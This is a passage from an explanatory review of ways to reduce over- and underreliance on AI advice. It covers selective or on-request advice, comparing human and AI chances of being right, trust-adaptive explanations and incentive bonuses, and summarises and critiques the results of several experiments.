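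Telling her that the AI agrees would not help with these pupils and might make her more confident in a wrong answer. She would need a reason to look again other than disagreement with the AI, such as the AI's low confidence or a colleague's separate judgment based on different information.

### Letting the system choose the case

A system can also show advice only when it predicts that the advice will help. In a large experiment reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), an algorithm that did this improved decisions more than fixed ways of giving advice.

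Withholding some advice may also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, and the other only on some, chosen at random. Selective advice raised acceptance among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance and tended to lower it among those who didn't. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own view, which self-perceived experts were spared when the AI gave none. All the advice was appropriate, so the experiment could measure changes in underreliance but not in overreliance. If some advice had been wrong, the self-perceived experts might have accepted more of that too.

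Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built an early system that estimated whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right about each case. Participants predicted from five facts whether someone earned more than $50,000. They first judged 20 cases alone. The system inferred a set of rules from their answers, which they could correct. For a new case, it found the ten most similar past cases with known outcomes, used the rules to predict what the person would have answered, and calculated

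estimated chance of being right = (1/10) Σ [*wᵢrᵢ* + (1 − *wᵢ*) × 0.5].

Here *rᵢ* is 1 if the person's predicted answer to past case *i* was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *wᵢ* is closer to 1 the more similar that case is. Suppose the rules imply that the teacher would have been right about eight of the ten most similar pupils. If those pupils were identical to the new one, her estimated chance of being right would be 80%. If each had a weight of 0.5, it would be 65%, because less similar cases pull the estimate towards 50%. The system compared this estimate with the AI's calibrated confidence.

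The main experiment, with 289 people, tested three ways to use the comparison. The AI alone was right about 70% of the cases.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's prediction and confidence | 72.0% |
| Prediction and both estimated chances | 75.8% |
| Prediction first if the AI seemed stronger; own judgement first if the person did | 76.7% |
| Explanation always; prediction only if the AI seemed stronger | 75.4% |

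Adapting the order improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence (p = .027), while the evidence for the other two methods was borderline (p = .078 for each). Adapting the order and hiding some predictions both reduced agreement with wrong advice, and neither clearly reduced agreement with correct advice. However, hiding the prediction did some harm when the system rated the person as stronger than the AI but the AI was right. All these results come from the same 20 cases, and the AI was wrong about only six of them.

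The method is demanding, since users must judge 20 cases alone and then review the rules before they get any help. Participants also found the system more complex when it displayed both chances or changed the order. The review may not be worth the effort, because in a preliminary study with 30 people, the revised rules predicted 80.7% of their later answers, not clearly better than the original rules' 77.5%.

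Another option is to show evidence without the AI's judgement, so that users have no answer to copy, although they still have to read the evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked whether AI-generated sentences were factually correct. Showing them search results and selected evidence did not cause overreliance, but adding the AI's judgement and confidence did.

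How much any of these systems can gain depends on how often the person is right when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, factual claims, long texts and deception. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to just 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

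The researchers then took questions on which the AI had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not clearly improve where the AI was wrong. Directing people to cases where the AI is unsure therefore isn't enough if they can't spot its errors.

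### Responding to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed what people saw according to how much they trusted the AI. Lay people answered science questions (30 people per condition) and doctors diagnosed written cases (20 per condition). Each person worked through 30 problems, answering each one alone before seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence. After each final decision, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

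When the AI wrongly contradicted the doctors, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When it correctly contradicted them, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The paper reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching, far above the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found between trust and accepting suggestions. But the higher correlations use the average switch rate at each trust score, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Trust can therefore predict the average switch rate well but individual decisions poorly.

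If trust was below 5, the system added a short explanation supporting the AI's answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text in advance. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% and improved final accuracy by 10–19%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was high, the opposing reasons reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. The sum of the underreliance and overreliance rates also fell in both cases, so people were not just following all advice more or less often.

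In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by contrast, for each percentage point by which richer interfaces increased how often people followed right advice, people overrode wrong advice 0.88 points less often. This is close to the 1-point drop that would occur if agreement rose equally for right and wrong advice.

Showing the doctors supporting explanations on every problem made them less accurate overall, perhaps because they saw many persuasive arguments for wrong diagnoses. A further test used the science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. Adapting to trust lowered overreliance when trust was high from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance when trust was low from 65.1% to 44.4%.

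Some of the benefit may have come from extra time, because people who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance when trust was high, even without an explanation. A 10-second message falsely saying that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

The comparisons at low and high trust are also less reliable than a fully randomised comparison, because an explanation can change later trust, which is the problem Montgomery and colleagues described. It is reassuring that the adaptive groups also did better in nearly all the comparisons across whole sessions, but the researchers did not test those differences for significance.

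Using this method at work would be difficult. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but their best estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.51) and identified high and low trust poorly. A system would therefore have to ask for a rating after every decision. It would also need prompt feedback to keep those ratings informed, which isn't possible when, for example, a teacher doesn't learn the grades until June. Finally, a trust rating of 9 is reasonable if the AI is much more accurate than the user, and giving that user reasons to doubt the AI could then do harm.

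### Paying people to judge for themselves

People may also accept advice because checking it takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can be rational even for someone who knows exactly how accurate both sides are. Let *p* be the AI's chance of being right, *q* the person's own chance, γ the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of working it out. The person does best to accept the advice when

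*p* ≥ *q* − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose the teacher would be right 70% of the time (*q* = 0.7) and the AI 65%. If the reward and penalty add up to 10 pence, judging for herself earns her 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 pence more on average than copying the AI. If she would pay 1 penny to avoid the effort (λ = 1), she is better off copying the AI, even though it is less accurate. A bonus of λ/*q*, here about 1.4 pence, for each right answer she works out herself would offset the effort on average and remove this incentive to copy.

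The researchers tested such bonuses with 180 people, 60 in each group, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

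| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus at low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed how often people chose to solve the images, but this overstates the change in reliance because some people pressed "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. The rate of pressing "solve" and submitting an answer that matched the AI's was 17% without a bonus, 45% with the bonus on every image and 32% with the targeted one, though some of these people had probably worked out the answer themselves. Holstein and colleagues report underreliance on images where the AI was stronger,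 because people accepted its answer less often there. Yet accuracy on those images rose, so many of these people must have found the right answer themselves or copied it from the AI.

The evidence that bonuses improve accuracy is much weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. The paper reports t = 5.04 for the targeted bonus's overall gain of 0.09 standard deviations. With two groups of 60 people, an effect that small would normally give a t of about 0.5. The researchers gave more weight to people who completed more images, and their test apparently counted the weights as extra participants. Even the 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI could be due to chance.

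The targeted bonus also increased mental effort and slowed people down. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 16.3 right answers in five minutes without a bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. A bonus that raises average accuracy can therefore reduce the total number of right answers when time is short.

### Matching the method to the task

In the face-matching task, showing advice after every disagreement corrected 58 mistakes for every 9 it introduced. Hiding all advice would therefore be better only if an introduced mistake did more than about six times as much harm as a missed correction. For the pass-or-fail teacher, the counts were 18 corrected and 5 introduced, so this threshold is 3.6. The threshold falls as the person becomes more accurate relative to the AI, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to turn wrong.

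Advice on request suits people who are about as accurate as the AI and can tell when they need help. It also saves time, since the face-matching participants looked at only about a quarter of the predictions. It is a poor choice when the AI is far more accurate and people are often wrong without realising it.

Showing advice only after the user disagrees with the AI suits tasks where rejecting a right prediction does the most harm. In the face-matching task, it led to about 16 fewer rejections of right predictions per 1,000 decisions than concurrent advice, but 7 more agreements with wrong ones. On these rough figures, it is better unless agreeing with a wrong prediction is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk work such as passport control because it makes people more sceptical. Their own results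 are evidence against this if the main danger is that officers miss the AI's errors. At a border, though, the harm depends on whether an officer admits an impostor or delays a genuine traveller, and either can follow from trusting the AI too much or too little, so a designer would need to count those outcomes directly.

Estimating who is more likely to be right makes sense for repeated, similar decisions with known past outcomes, such as a school with several years of grades might have, where the person and the AI have comparable accuracy but different weaknesses. Interventions based on trust require outcomes to be known soon after each decision, and suit work where a pause of 10 or 15 seconds does little harm compared with an error. Bonuses can be used when outcomes take longer to arrive, but the employer has to know where human judgement improves decisions and be willing to accept slower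 work.

None of these methods is enough by itself when an error missed by both the person and the AI would have very serious consequences. The face-matching officer and the AI compare the same two photographs, so a second document or a question to the traveller may reveal an error that both have missed.
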